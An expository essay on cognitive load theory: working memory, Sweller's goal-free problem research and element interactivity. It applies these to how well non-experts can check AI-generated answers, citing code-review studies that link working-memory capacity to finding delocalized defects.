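# Cognitive load theory and the checking of AI-generated solutions by non-experts

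## Working memory, expertise and the argument about AI answers

Cognitive load theory is a theory of learning and teaching. John Sweller, an educational psychologist in Australia, first described it in full in 1988, and he and others have developed it since. It starts from the fact that people can think about only a few new things at once, although they can draw on an enormous amount of what they already know. Sweller used this to explain why some ways of teaching fail, and in particular why beginners who spend their time solving problems often learn little from it.

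A person with no training in a subject can now ask an AI system for a computer program, a proof, a tax calculation or a medical opinion and get a complete answer in seconds, but somebody still has to decide whether the answer is correct. Several writers have put cognitive load theory to a second use by arguing that people without the relevant expertise will do this badly, in large part because of cognitive load. Their argument depends first on what psychologists know about memory.

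### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is the mental system that holds and manipulates a few items of information for a few seconds. Somebody adding 47 and 38 in their head uses it to remember the carried 1 while adding the tens. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two, and called the items chunks. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence and estimated about four, the figure Nielsen tells software designers to plan for in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*. Neither number is exact, since people can typically repeat back about seven digits but only about five words, and fewer long words than short ones.

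The contents of working memory also fade within seconds unless the person keeps refreshing them, which is why people mutter a phone number until they have dialled it. Some psychologists think memory traces decay with time, others think new items interfere with old ones, and no single hypothesis fits all the data. Whatever the cause, the argument about AI answers depends only on the fact that working memory holds little information, and only briefly.

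Long-term memory has no known limit of this kind, and its contents change how much working memory can do. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) restate the theory after twenty years of further work in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. They insist that the limits apply to new information and effectively disappear when a person is working with familiar material from long-term memory. For example, a few people have learned, with long training, to repeat back as many as 80 digits. One person whom the psychologist Anders Ericsson studied knew a great many racing times from the history of sport, and heard each small group of digits as a time. Each group then counted as one item, so the person could remember more digits without any increase in working memory itself.

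The classic demonstration comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that masters considered no more possible moves than weaker players but, unlike them, could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur ("Class A") and a beginner. Each saw positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

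If masters had better memories in general, they would have done better on the random boards too. Chase and Simon proposed that masters and beginners have room for about the same number of chunks, but that masters' chunks are far larger. If a master can recall 20 or more pieces with room for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five related pieces, such as a chain of pawns. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed how quickly players set down the pieces. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to be related, for example by defending one another or standing side by side. When the pauses were longer, the relations between pieces were much closer to chance.

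Chase and Simon tested only three players, and they began with the hypothesis that stronger players hold the same number of chunks, but larger ones, so the experiment supports that hypothesis without settling it. Later work has kept the idea of chunks but revised the number. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, ran the recall task on both physical boards and a computer display, and in most cases people recalled no more than three chunks. The revision makes it harder to give an exact capacity, but it doesn't undermine the broader idea that expertise changes what counts as one item.

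Cognitive load theorists call these stored structures schemas. A schema lets a person recognise a type of problem and the steps needed to solve it, and treat many details as one item. An experienced programmer sees a loop that adds up a list of prices as one item, while a newcomer sees a variable set to zero, a counter, a stopping condition and an addition, and has to work out how they fit together. A non-expert, in this sense, is anyone who lacks the schemas for the domain in question, whatever their general ability, so even a chess master is a non-expert when looking at a random board.

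### Three kinds of load

How hard something is to understand therefore depends on the reader as well as the material. Sweller and his co-authors use the term element interactivity for the number of items a person must hold in mind together to understand something, given what they already know. Their example is the printed word "characteristics". A fluent reader retrieves it as one element without noticing, while somebody just learning to read English has to assemble it from a long row of squiggles and may run out of working memory before the end. Sweller and colleagues conclude that measures of complexity are "largely useless" if they ignore what the person knows, a criticism that applies to measuring the complexity of an AI answer by its length.

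Cognitive load theory divides load into kinds. One kind, intrinsic load, comes from the material itself and depends on what the person already knows. A learner driver pulling away on a steep hill has to manage the clutch, accelerator, handbrake and mirror at once, and a change in one requires a change in another. An experienced driver can do the same while holding a conversation. Intrinsic load falls only if the task becomes easier or the person learns more.

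Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented or how the task is set up. Suppose the instructor explains the hill start from a booklet with a diagram of the pedals on one page and its key on another. The learner has to remember letters and labels while flipping between the pages. This work has nothing to do with driving, and a better booklet would remove it.

Germane load is the name for working-memory resources spent on building schemas. The learner spends some when she attends to how the engine note drops just as the clutch begins to bite, so that next time the sound alone will tell her what to do. Its place in the theory has changed. In 1998 Sweller and his colleagues counted it as a third quantity:

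total load = intrinsic + extraneous + germane

They assumed that when better teaching cut extraneous load, germane load took its place. But in that case the total should have stayed where it was, and numerous studies found that it fell. Around 2010 Sweller revised the account. In the current version

total load = intrinsic + extraneous

and "germane" describes how much of a person's working memory goes to the intrinsic part instead of the extraneous part. Somebody who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not be trying to build a schema at all, so the other two kinds matter more for checking.

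### From learners to checkers

With these pieces in place, the argument about AI answers runs as follows.

1. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once.
2. Non-experts lack the schemas that would let them treat many details of a solution as one item.
3. Checking a complex solution means relating many of its items to one another.
4. So a non-expert who checks a complex solution has more to hold in mind than working memory can handle.
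5. So non-experts miss errors in AI answers that experts would catch.

Writers on AI mostly state this argument more loosely. The most direct version comes from Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, a framework for deciding which tasks to hand to an AI system. They sort tasks partly by what the person already knows. They argue that if she has no schemas for the task, handing it over feels like relief, but she cannot evaluate the output critically, and her extraneous load rises because she must work through unfamiliar material without prior knowledge to relate it to. If she has the schemas, they argue, she checks the output efficiently and has capacity left to improve it. Tsim and Gutoreva ran no experiment, and they deduced the "high" and "low" loads they assign to each kind of task from the theory.

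One of those deductions is doubtful, because load that comes from a reader's unfamiliarity with the material looks intrinsic, not extraneous, on Sweller's definition. One could reply that the load is extraneous because it comes from presenting the task as a finished AI answer to read, and a different presentation would have avoided it. A clearer layout or a better explanation could remove extraneous load and let a non-expert check well. But if the load is intrinsic, better formatting will not help her much, and she needs an easier answer to check or more knowledge of the subject.

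*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary, applies the idea to scientific research. It uses "verification debt" for the validation work still outstanding before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim that carries this debt may still be true. The debt begins when a researcher bases another claim or decision on an unchecked idea, so an idea that remains openly provisional carries none.

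They trace the debt to two pressures. The first is time. An AI system may produce a derivation or a literature review in moments, while an expert may have to read the original sources or repeat the analysis to check it. The length of the output is a poor guide to how long this takes, because a brief reply can introduce an assumption that needs days of investigation, and a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They call the second pressure the "cognitive gap", meaning that the output demands more effort than the checker has the expertise, attention and capacity to give. They cite Sweller's 1988 paper in discussing this gap. Cognitive load adds to it, they write, when an exchange with an AI system yields more information and more complex relationships than a researcher can hold and examine at once, and the problem gets worse outside the researcher's own field. A specialist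 may spot a familiar limitation quickly, while a doctoral student or a colleague from another discipline needs much more background work to reach the same judgement.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's main illustration is recent mathematics. Mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, when a month later the company released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of verification, and some entries were later revised or withdrawn. The example shows that AI can produce results faster than people can check them, but it is weaker evidence about working memory, because the checkers were experts and were at least partly short of time. Celik and Al-Hashimi offer no experiment that would separate the effects of limited time from those of limited working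 memory. They describe their own remedy, a shared map of which claims depend on which and who has checked them, as a set of propositions for others to test.

Fred Paas, who co-wrote the 1998 and 2019 statements of the theory, is also the fourth author of a review that covers AI, *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues compare the limits of human working memory with those of AI systems, which fail in similar ways when a task exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. They argue that both have a limited workspace and rely on chunking, but that people differ in being aware of their own thinking. They propose a model called "bounded agent complementarity", in which load shifts between person and machine during a task, and discuss its implications for education, medicine and aviation. The review lends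 the first premise some authority in the context of AI, but a model of how to share load does not directly address what a layperson will overlook in a wrong answer.

A further version of the argument concerns how people acquire schemas. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, raises the concern that students who let AI carry out the routine steps never make those steps automatic. They then never free up the working memory that harder work requires, although they can still hand in something that looks like an analysis or an evaluation. If this is right, today's students would be less able to check AI answers later, and premise 2 would apply to more people over time.

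This argument extends the theory beyond its original subject. Sweller and his co-authors set out to explain how the load of learning tasks affects students' ability to take in new information and store knowledge in long-term memory. They care about what a student can do afterwards. A checker has to judge whether a particular solution is right, and she can do that successfully even if she forgets the solution the next day. Evidence that overload hampers learning therefore does not by itself show that overload hides errors, and each premise of the argument needs its own evidence from studies of checking.

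The first premise is the strongest, because it was never specifically about learning. Miller's work on digits and Chase and Simon's work on chessboards concern what people can hold in mind for any purpose. The second is true almost by definition if "non-expert" means a person without the schemas. How much this affects the load of somebody working with an AI system remains uncertain, though there is a little evidence. In *ExPerT* (2026), participants worked with a language model and then rated their workload on scales from 0 to 20. Those who considered themselves more expert reported less mental demand and less stress, but slightly more effort (13.8 against 12.2 for novices). Perhaps the experts had spare capacity and used it. But participants rated both their own expertise and their own load, and their task was not to find mistakes.

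Premise 3 is true of some checking but not all. An AI answer stays on the screen, so the checker can reread it or make notes, which a chess player with a five-second glimpse cannot. Chase and Simon also ran a second task in which players copied a position that remained in view, and the beginner could make up for small chunks by looking again. Checking a column of sums is similar, since each line can be right or wrong on its own. A non-local error, however, is visible only to someone who compares two separated parts of the solution. For example, a proof might assume on its first page that a number is positive and on its ninth page use a case where it is negative. Each page may look fine on its own, and being able to scroll back gives limited help to a reader who does not know which parts to compare.

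The step from overload to missed errors has the least evidence. An overloaded checker might slow down, ask somebody else or refuse to accept the answer instead of missing the error. A checker might also miss an error without being overloaded, because she did not know the relevant fact or hardly looked. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring load during checking, which experiments on error detection do not always do. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) asked participants to judge whether a language model's answers to 15 questions were correct, varying the length of the answers, and participants mostly accepted the model's answers. Longer answers necessarily took more time and effort to read, so load varied with length, and the study had no separate measure of load to distinguish the effects of the two.

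## What Sweller's 1988 paper showed

Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), which Celik and Al-Hashimi cite, mainly argues that the way beginning students solve mathematics and physics problems leaves them little capacity to learn from the work. Whether this claim is relevant to checking depends on where Sweller thought the load came from.

The work grew out of a number puzzle. In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller (2016) recalls giving undergraduates a starting number and asking them to reach a target using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. Alternating the two moves solved every problem. The students rarely failed, but very few noticed the pattern, which the experimenter could have taught them in one sentence.

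*How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, an essay on the theory's history, works through a version of the problem in which the goal is to turn 54 into 210 and the two allowed moves are multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. Because 54 is too small, a solver multiplies and gets 162. That is still too small, so she multiplies again, overshoots to 486, and subtracts 69 four times to reach 210. Alternating the moves would have taken four steps instead of six (162, 93, 279, 210). But the second step goes from 162 down to 93, away from the target, so someone watching the distance to the target has no reason to try it.

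### Working back from the goal

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had named this strategy means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, looks for a move that reduces the difference, makes it, and repeats. If no move leads straight to the goal, she sets up a subgoal and works on that first, so in mathematics and physics she often works backwards from what she wants to find.

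The problem that Sweller analysed most closely in 1988 is about a car that starts from rest and accelerates steadily. The solver knows the distance and the time and must find the final speed. With round numbers, suppose the car covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. Three equations connect the quantities:

distance = average speed × time

final speed = 2 × average speed

final speed = acceleration × time

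A beginner starts from the final speed, because that is what she has to find. The second equation contains it, but also contains the average speed, which she doesn't know, so finding that becomes a subgoal. The first equation gives it as 300 ÷ 20, or 15 metres per second. Now she has to remember why she wanted the average speed, go back to the second equation and double it to get 30. If she had begun with the third equation, she would have made acceleration her subgoal, but she couldn't have found it without already knowing the final speed, because no other equation contains acceleration.

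Someone with a schema for such problems recognises the type, then works forwards by dividing and doubling, without needing any subgoals. A beginner has to keep in mind what she knows, what she needs to find, the gap between them, the equations that might close it and any unfinished subgoals.

Sweller thought that means-ends analysis interferes with learning in two ways, both mentioned in the paper's abstract. The first is selective attention. The mental processes that solve a problem and those that build a schema "overlap insufficiently", so a student can solve a problem without building a schema. She can reduce the distance to the goal without looking back at her moves or noticing that this sequence of moves works for this type of problem, which is the knowledge a schema would contain. This could happen even to somebody with unlimited working memory. The second is limited capacity. Means-ends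 analysis takes up so much working memory that too little remains for learning, even if the student wants to learn.

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Telling students to look out for a pattern could help if the trouble is attention, but if the trouble is capacity, the instruction gives them one more thing to hold in mind and may make matters worse. According to *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, attention had been the main explanation in Sweller's earlier work and cognitive load replaced it in 1988, but he allowed that "we could just as easily describe these circumstances in attentional terms".

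The essay suggests that Sweller changed terms because of an interest in computer models of the mind. This fits his recollection that he spent part of 1984 in Pittsburgh, then the centre of research on problem solving, trying and failing to persuade people there that students learn little by solving problems. He wrote a computational model because researchers there put great weight on them.

### The computer model

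To show that means-ends analysis imposes a heavy cognitive load, Sweller needed a comparison. He could prevent students from using the strategy, without changing the subject matter, by removing the problem's specific goal. A student asked to find angle X can work backwards from it, which isn't possible when the task is to find as many angles as possible. Sweller and his colleagues had already found that students learned more from such goal-free problems, and Ayres (1998) lists studies in mechanics, trigonometry, geometry and biology in which groups without a specific goal typically did significantly better.

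The model is a production system, a program made of if-then rules and a working memory. Working memory here means the list of statements the program currently holds, such as "the time is 20 seconds". On each cycle, the program looks for a rule whose conditions all match statements on the list, carries it out and updates the list.

Sweller wrote two versions of a program for the car problem, one with the stated goal and one with the instruction "calculate as many variables as you can". The version with a stated goal has to set a subgoal when something is missing, calculate when nothing is, and return to the original question. Sweller used four rules for this. The goal-free version needs only one: if an equation has a single unknown, calculate it. Applied to the car problem, that rule produces the average speed, then the final speed, then the acceleration, which the stated goal doesn't require.

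| | Stated goal | "Calculate as many variables as you can" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the program | 4 | 1 |
| Cycles needed | 5 | 3 |
| Conditions matched | 29 | 17 |
| Most statements in working memory at once | 16 | 14 |

Every count is higher for the stated goal, and Sweller took this as support for the view that means-ends analysis imposes the heavier load. But the counts don't all measure the same thing. The 29 and 17 are totals, and the stated-goal program ran for longer. Per cycle, the stated-goal and goal-free programs matched almost the same number of conditions (5.8 and 5.7), so the higher total doesn't show that the stated-goal program had more work to do at any one moment.

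De Jong argued in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (2009), a critical review, that the load at a given moment is what matters for a theory about a limited workspace. The total load over a task does not show whether people exceeded their capacity at some point during it. The peak number of statements is the only count in the model that clearly describes a single moment, and it has the smallest gap, 16 against 14.

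Neither number can be compared with Miller's seven chunks or Cowan's four, because the program has no limit on its memory and its statements include facts that a student would read off the page. Another programmer might have divided the same information into more or fewer statements. Taken literally, the numbers would put both solvers far over the limit, and the goal-free student should have learned nothing either. So the model shows that a stated goal requires more bookkeeping. To conclude that a stated goal overloads students, one has to assume that people follow means-ends analysis when they have one, that the program's bookkeeping corresponds to load in a human mind, and that learning draws on the same capacity as the search.

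### The experiment

Sweller tested the comparison on 24 Year 10 students, about 15 or 16 years old, with 12 in each group. One group solved trigonometry problems with a stated goal, and the other solved them without one. As a second task, the students then had to reproduce the preceding problem from memory. If solving toward a goal uses more working memory, less should remain for remembering the problem.

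The students with a stated goal did remember less. They averaged 2.4 errors in the position of angles, against 1.1 in the goal-free group, and 2.6 errors in the values of sides, against 1.3. The groups did not differ in how long they took on the trigonometry or in how many mathematical errors they made.

Sweller explained this last result by saying that the goal-free students had spare capacity and used it for the second task, so the benefit appeared in their memory for the problems and not in their trigonometry. The result needs explaining because a heavier load from a stated goal might be expected to cause slower work or more mistakes. His explanation is reasonable for an experiment with two tasks. De Jong describes the usual logic of such experiments as inferring the load of the main task from how badly people do on the second one, and this is easier when performance on the main task is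 equal. With 12 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in mathematical errors.

Few other results would have counted against the account. If both groups had remembered the problems equally well and the stated-goal group had made more mathematical errors, one could say that the goal-free students had spent their spare capacity on the trigonometry. If the stated-goal group had done worse at both tasks, one could say that the extra load was enough to impair both. If the groups had done equally well at both, perhaps the problems were too easy to fill anybody's working memory. The account would have been in real trouble only if the stated-goal students had done better at one task without doing worse at the other. That could have happened, so the experiment tested the hypothesis, but only weakly. A stronger test would specify beforehand where spare capacity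 will go, for instance by instructing all the students to put the trigonometry first.

Sweller came to see a similar danger in germane load. *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?* reports that he dropped it as a separate quantity because researchers were using it to explain the success of every teaching method that worked, and because it allowed the theory to explain all experimental results, so the theory could not be shown false.

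The experiment also does not separate Sweller's two mechanisms, selective attention and limited working memory capacity. A student looking for one particular side can ignore where the other angles are, and if she has hardly looked at them, she will misplace them later even if she had working memory to spare. The goal-free group may have made fewer errors because they had looked over the whole diagram. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a stated goal makes people remember less of the problem, but weaker evidence that they remember less because they run short of capacity.

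### Mistakes made while solving

Mistakes matter more than memory for the argument about AI answers, and Sweller could draw on an earlier study of them. In 1985 he and Elizabeth Owen, a mathematics teacher, gave students trigonometry problems with and without stated goals. Students who were given goals made four to six times as many errors as those who weren't.

That very large difference is hard to attribute to attention alone, since a student working toward a goal has every reason to attend to the calculation in front of her. In the 1988 study, by contrast, the two groups made about equally many mathematical errors. Sweller's account explains both results. In 1985 there was no reproduction task, so students used their spare capacity to get the trigonometry right, while in 1988 they used it to remember. If this account is right, adding a memory task should shrink the difference in errors,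 and removing it should bring the difference back. Comparing the two studies is only a rough test because they also differed in other ways. A proper test would give comparable students the same problems with and without the memory task.

Ayres and Sweller later studied where in a solution students make mistakes. In experiments published in 1990 and described in Ayres (2000), students solved two-step geometry problems. They had to calculate one angle, the subgoal, before they could calculate the angle the question asked for, the goal, and they made more errors on the subgoal. This would be expected if load causes the errors, because students have to keep the second step in mind while working on the first, but have nothing else to remember once they reach the second.

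Specific goals may hamper learning for reasons other than limited working memory capacity. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of the competing accounts, compares Sweller's theory with a "dual space" theory from Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak. They propose that a learner can search among the states of a problem or among the rules that govern it. A specific goal keeps her attention on the states, and without one she is freer to form and test hypotheses about the rules. This explanation doesn't depend on working memory running out. The review also covers research by Miller, Lehman and Koedinger, who found that specific goals can help learning as well as hinder it.

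The effect of removing a specific goal also seems to depend on difficulty. In *When the goal gets in the way* (2009), participants tried to discover the rule governing how a set of scales would behave. When the examples were misleading, participants without a specific goal became fixated on wrong hypotheses, but those with one did not. Participants with specific goals also did better on a later test of difficult problems. If removing the goal mainly frees up capacity, we would expect it to help most when the problems are hard.

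Sweller writes that the goal-free effect in a way gave rise to cognitive load theory. He built the theory partly to explain why goal-free problems work, so its ability to explain them is not independent evidence that it is true. The errors at the subgoal stage are more useful as evidence because they are a further consequence of the theory.

Some results also conflict with Sweller's conclusion that teachers should rely much less on problem solving. *Revisiting cognitive load theory* (2020) points to studies of "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it and learn more as a result. In 2015 Slava Kalyuga, a long-standing colleague of Sweller's, responded to such results by narrowing the theory's scope. Kalyuga argued that a novice who tries out values of x in 2x = 10 may not learn the procedure for solving equations but does find out how the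 two sides depend on each other. Sweller was unpersuaded and objected that some of the productive failure experiments changed more than one thing at a time.

### From solving to checking

Sweller's 1988 paper compares two ways of solving problems and measures what people remember or learn. No participant judges whether another person's solution is right. This matters because solving and checking differ in one important demand on working memory. The load Sweller describes comes from searching for moves, which a finished solution already contains.

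For the car problem, an AI system might answer that the average speed is 300 ÷ 20 = 15 metres per second and the final speed is therefore 30. Someone checking this answer does not have to choose between three equations or return to a subgoal. De Jong counts the search by people without schemas as a source of extraneous load, and lists worked solutions among the remedies. According to the theory, then, giving someone a complete answer removes the main burden that Sweller identified in 1988. If checking overloads people, the load must come from something else, such as the number of parts they have to relate to one another.

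Selective attention may apply more easily to checking AI-generated solutions. A student with a stated goal attends to whatever brings it closer and neglects the rest of the problem. Someone who wants a working program or a completed tax form also has a goal, and might check only whether the answer seems to meet it. This is an analogy, not a finding. If it is right, that person could miss an error even with plenty of working memory to spare.

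The burden comes back when a checker solves the problem again herself and compares the results, as she naturally may if she doesn't trust the answer. Without a schema she will probably work back from the goal, as Sweller's students did, and his account of means-ends analysis then applies to her. The same can happen on a smaller scale when a solution skips steps. If line 4 does not obviously follow from line 3, the checker has to work out how to get from one to the other, which is a small problem of the kind Sweller studied.

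When she re-solves the problem, she may also make the mistakes that Owen and Sweller counted. If her final speed differs from the AI system's, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but a beginner working under a heavy cognitive load has good reason to suspect her own.

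## How many things a checker must hold in mind at once

A checker who is given a finished solution does not have to search for moves, the process Sweller described in 1988, but she still has to relate the parts of the solution to one another. The difficulty of doing so depends on element interactivity, which cognitive load theorists estimate by counting the interacting elements.

### Counting elements

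Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, explain how to count the interacting elements in a task. An element is a concept or procedure that a person has to learn, and elements interact when the person can't understand one without considering the others. In their main example, solving a/b = c for a, they count everything a novice would have to deal with while working through the solution.

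| What the novice has to process | Elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The equation a/b = c | 5 | 5 |
| The instruction to solve for a | 1 | 6 |
| Removing the b under the a by multiplying the left side by b | 4 | 10 |
| Multiplying the right side by b as well, to keep the sides equal | 3 | 13 |
| The new equation, ab/b = cb | 7 | 20 |
| Cancelling b on the left, which leaves a by itself | 7 | 27 |
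| Seeing that a = cb solves the problem | 1 | 28 |

According to Chen and colleagues, all 28 elements interact, so a novice must at some point process them together to understand the solution. An expert has the whole procedure in long-term memory and retrieves it as a single element. The algebra is the same for both, yet only two of 24 definitions of task complexity that Chen and colleagues take from an earlier survey refer to what the person already knows.

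A task can also be difficult without being high in element interactivity. Learning the symbols of the periodic table takes a long time, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about Cl and chlorine. Checking an AI-generated list of the symbols would be tedious and might require a reference book, but the checker could judge each entry separately, so the last would put no more strain on working memory than the first.

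### A wrong answer made of true lines

Even a short calculation can require the checker to relate its parts. Suppose the problem is to find how far a car travels if it starts from rest, accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² and averages 17 m/s. The car's speed rises evenly from zero, so its final speed is twice its average speed. Dividing the final speed by the acceleration gives the time, and multiplying the time by the average speed gives the distance. An AI system might leave out the first step, doubling the average speed.

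| | Correct solution | Flawed AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final speed | 2 × 17 m/s = 34 m/s | |
| Time | 34 m/s ÷ 2 m/s² = 17 s | 17 m/s ÷ 2 m/s² = 8.5 s |
| Distance | 17 m/s × 17 s = 289 m | 17 m/s × 8.5 s = 144.5 m |

Somebody who reads the flawed answer one line at a time can approve both lines, because the arithmetic and units in each are right. A car that gains 2 m/s every second takes 8.5 seconds to get from rest to 17 m/s, and a car that averages 17 m/s for 8.5 seconds covers 144.5 metres. But 17 m/s is the final speed in the first line and the average speed in the second. A car that accelerates steadily from rest to 17 m/s averages only 8.5 m/s.

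The checker can find the mistake by comparing what 17 stands for in the two lines, or by checking the first line against the question, which gives 17 as the average. Either way, she has to consider two separated parts together, so the error is non-local. She also has to know that the first line works only for a final speed, and if she doesn't, spare working memory won't help her.

We can count the elements roughly as Chen and colleagues do. For a novice, each line has about four: two numbers, the rule that combines them and the result. If she forgets the first line after approving it, she never has more than about four elements in mind. To notice the conflict while reading the second line, she also has to remember what 17 stood for in the first and compare that with what it stands for now, which brings the count to about six. That is a little more than Cowan's estimate of four chunks, but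 she could probably manage with both lines in front of her.

A longer answer makes this much harder. The checker doesn't know in advance which earlier quantity will conflict with a later one, so to notice every conflict as she reads, she would have to remember what every earlier quantity stood for. Otherwise she has to go back and compare lines. An answer with n lines contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of lines, so ten lines make 45 pairs and forty make 780. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but a non-expert may not know which ones matter.

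An expert with a schema for steady acceleration from rest, reading in the same answer that the average speed is 17 m/s, immediately expects a final speed of 34 m/s. The 17 in the first line therefore looks wrong as soon as she sees it. Whether an error is non-local in practice depends partly on the reader, as element interactivity does.

The example leads to a narrower prediction than the general argument that overload makes non-experts miss errors. People with greater working-memory capacity should find more non-local errors than other people, because finding these requires combining separated parts of the answer. They should find about as many local errors as everybody else, because a local error is visible within one line and the checker has little to hold in mind, however long the answer is.

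### Working memory in code review

Code review is a convenient place to test this prediction. Programmers read each other's changes to a program before accepting them, and researchers can plant errors in a change and count how many each reviewer finds. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an earlier study that concluded that defects are hard to find when spotting them requires information from across the software. But that difficulty could have many causes, and the prediction is about which reviewers find such defects.

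*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) is the most direct test. Fifty software developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. None had worked on jEdit before. The three changes contained 22 defects, most of them planted. Baum and colleagues classed six as "delocalized", meaning that finding them required, or was much easier with, combined knowledge of several parts of the code.

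One of the six was in a feature that let users rearrange columns. One part of the code defined an operation that took the column's old position first and its new position second. Another part called it with the new position first. Each part looked reasonable by itself, as the two lines about the car did.

After the reviews, 45 of the developers took a test of working-memory capacity. They saw letters one at a time, did simple arithmetic after each, then had to recall the letters in order. Baum and colleagues compared each developer's score with the number of defects that developer had found, using Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree. Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

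| Defects | Correlation with working-memory score (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|
| Delocalized | 0.24 (p = 0.019) |
| All others | −0.01 |
| All defects together | 0.05 (p = 0.31) |

This is the predicted pattern. It also counts against the simplest rival explanation, that people who score well on memory tests are generally smarter or try harder, because such people should also have found more of the other defects.

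The relation is not strong, though. A τ of 0.24 means that if we pick two reviewers at random, ignoring ties, the one with the better memory score found more delocalized defects about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 45 people, the true τ could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Baum and colleagues also didn't directly test whether the correlation was larger for delocalized defects than for others. Finding delocalized defects correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing (τ = 0.44) and with how often the person reviewed code (τ = 0.31) than with memory score. In their statistical model, ten more points on the 50-point memory test went with about 0.9 more delocalized defects found out of six, roughly the same increase as for 40 more minutes of reviewing.

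The people who finished were also a select group. Of the 92 who submitted the small review, 50 were in the final group, and the 42 who dropped out had done worse on that review. The finishers scored higher on the memory test than people in earlier studies, with many near the maximum. A more ordinary group might show a stronger relation, as Baum and colleagues expect. The participants also knew how to program, though they didn't know jEdit, and the code they read was written by people. The experiment is therefore evidence about one step in the argument, that working memory helps people find non-local errors, but it doesn't show how non-experts would do with AI answers.

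### Long solutions

If longer solutions give the checker more to remember, non-local errors should be harder to find in them. Baum and colleagues tested this with one type of error, swapped arguments like those in the column example. In the small change, which showed 31 lines of code, 76% of reviewers found the swap. One of the large changes showed 490 lines and contained two swaps, each of which reviewers found only 32% to 40% of the time.

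Their averages for all the defects suggest that an error is not hard to find just because it is delocalized. In the small change, reviewers found one of the two local errors on average, and they found the delocalized swap at a higher rate. In the two large changes, they found about 27% of the delocalized defects and 38% of the others. The comparison is rough because the planted errors also differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that separated parts cause trouble mainly when there is a lot of material between or around them.

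Overload is only one possible reason. Reviewers spent about eight and a half minutes on the 31 lines and 24 minutes on the 490, so each line of the large change got less than a fifth of the time. Some of that code had only been moved and needed less attention, but the reviewers may also have decided that reading everything closely wasn't worth it. If overload were responsible, the larger change should have hurt people with low memory scores most. Baum and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of this. They conclude that they can't tell whether reviewers were overloaded or put in less effort than the task needed.

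Records of real projects show the same difficulty. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 sets of proposed changes from 182 software projects, each covering several files. Review tools usually list the files alphabetically. Programmers later had to fix bugs in 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Each additional file in a set also reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. This looks more like declining attention than a failure to combine separated parts, since a file far down the list can contain errors that reviewers could find without reading the other files. The rate of later bugs was lowest in sets of around ten files, rather than in the smallest sets as a simple account based on load would predict, perhaps because reviewers of very small changes see too little of the context.

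Putting related parts next to each other should help if the trouble is remembering one part while reading another. Many programmers think it would. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that 57.6% thought alphabetical order made them switch context more often, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Baum and colleagues tested the idea by showing reviewers the large changes in better and worse orders, where a better order kept related parts together. Twenty-six of the 50 reviewers found the change in the worse order more complicated, and 13 found the opposite. In the most promising of three comparisons, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one, but that group had only 18 people and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). The other two comparisons showed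 almost no effect.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the memory part of the experiment. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, including Baum, came closest in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022). They gave the same three changes, with the same defects, to 67 professional developers in India, most of whom did not regularly review code. They didn't measure working-memory capacity, but after each review they asked the developers how demanding it had been and how much effort they had put in.

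These developers found 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones, while Baum's reviewers had found 59% in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, since developers with more experience of reviewing reported lower load (r = −0.38), as expected if schemas reduce it. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Baum's reviewers were volunteers with a chance of a cash prize, while the later group took part as a work assignment, and more than half of them had already worked over eight hours that day.

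In the later group, people who reported higher load tended to do better. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that novice reviewers may need a lot of mental effort to find any defects, so a low rating could mean that someone hardly engaged with the code. The reviewers found so few defects that the data offer little evidence about what separates good reviewers from bad ones.

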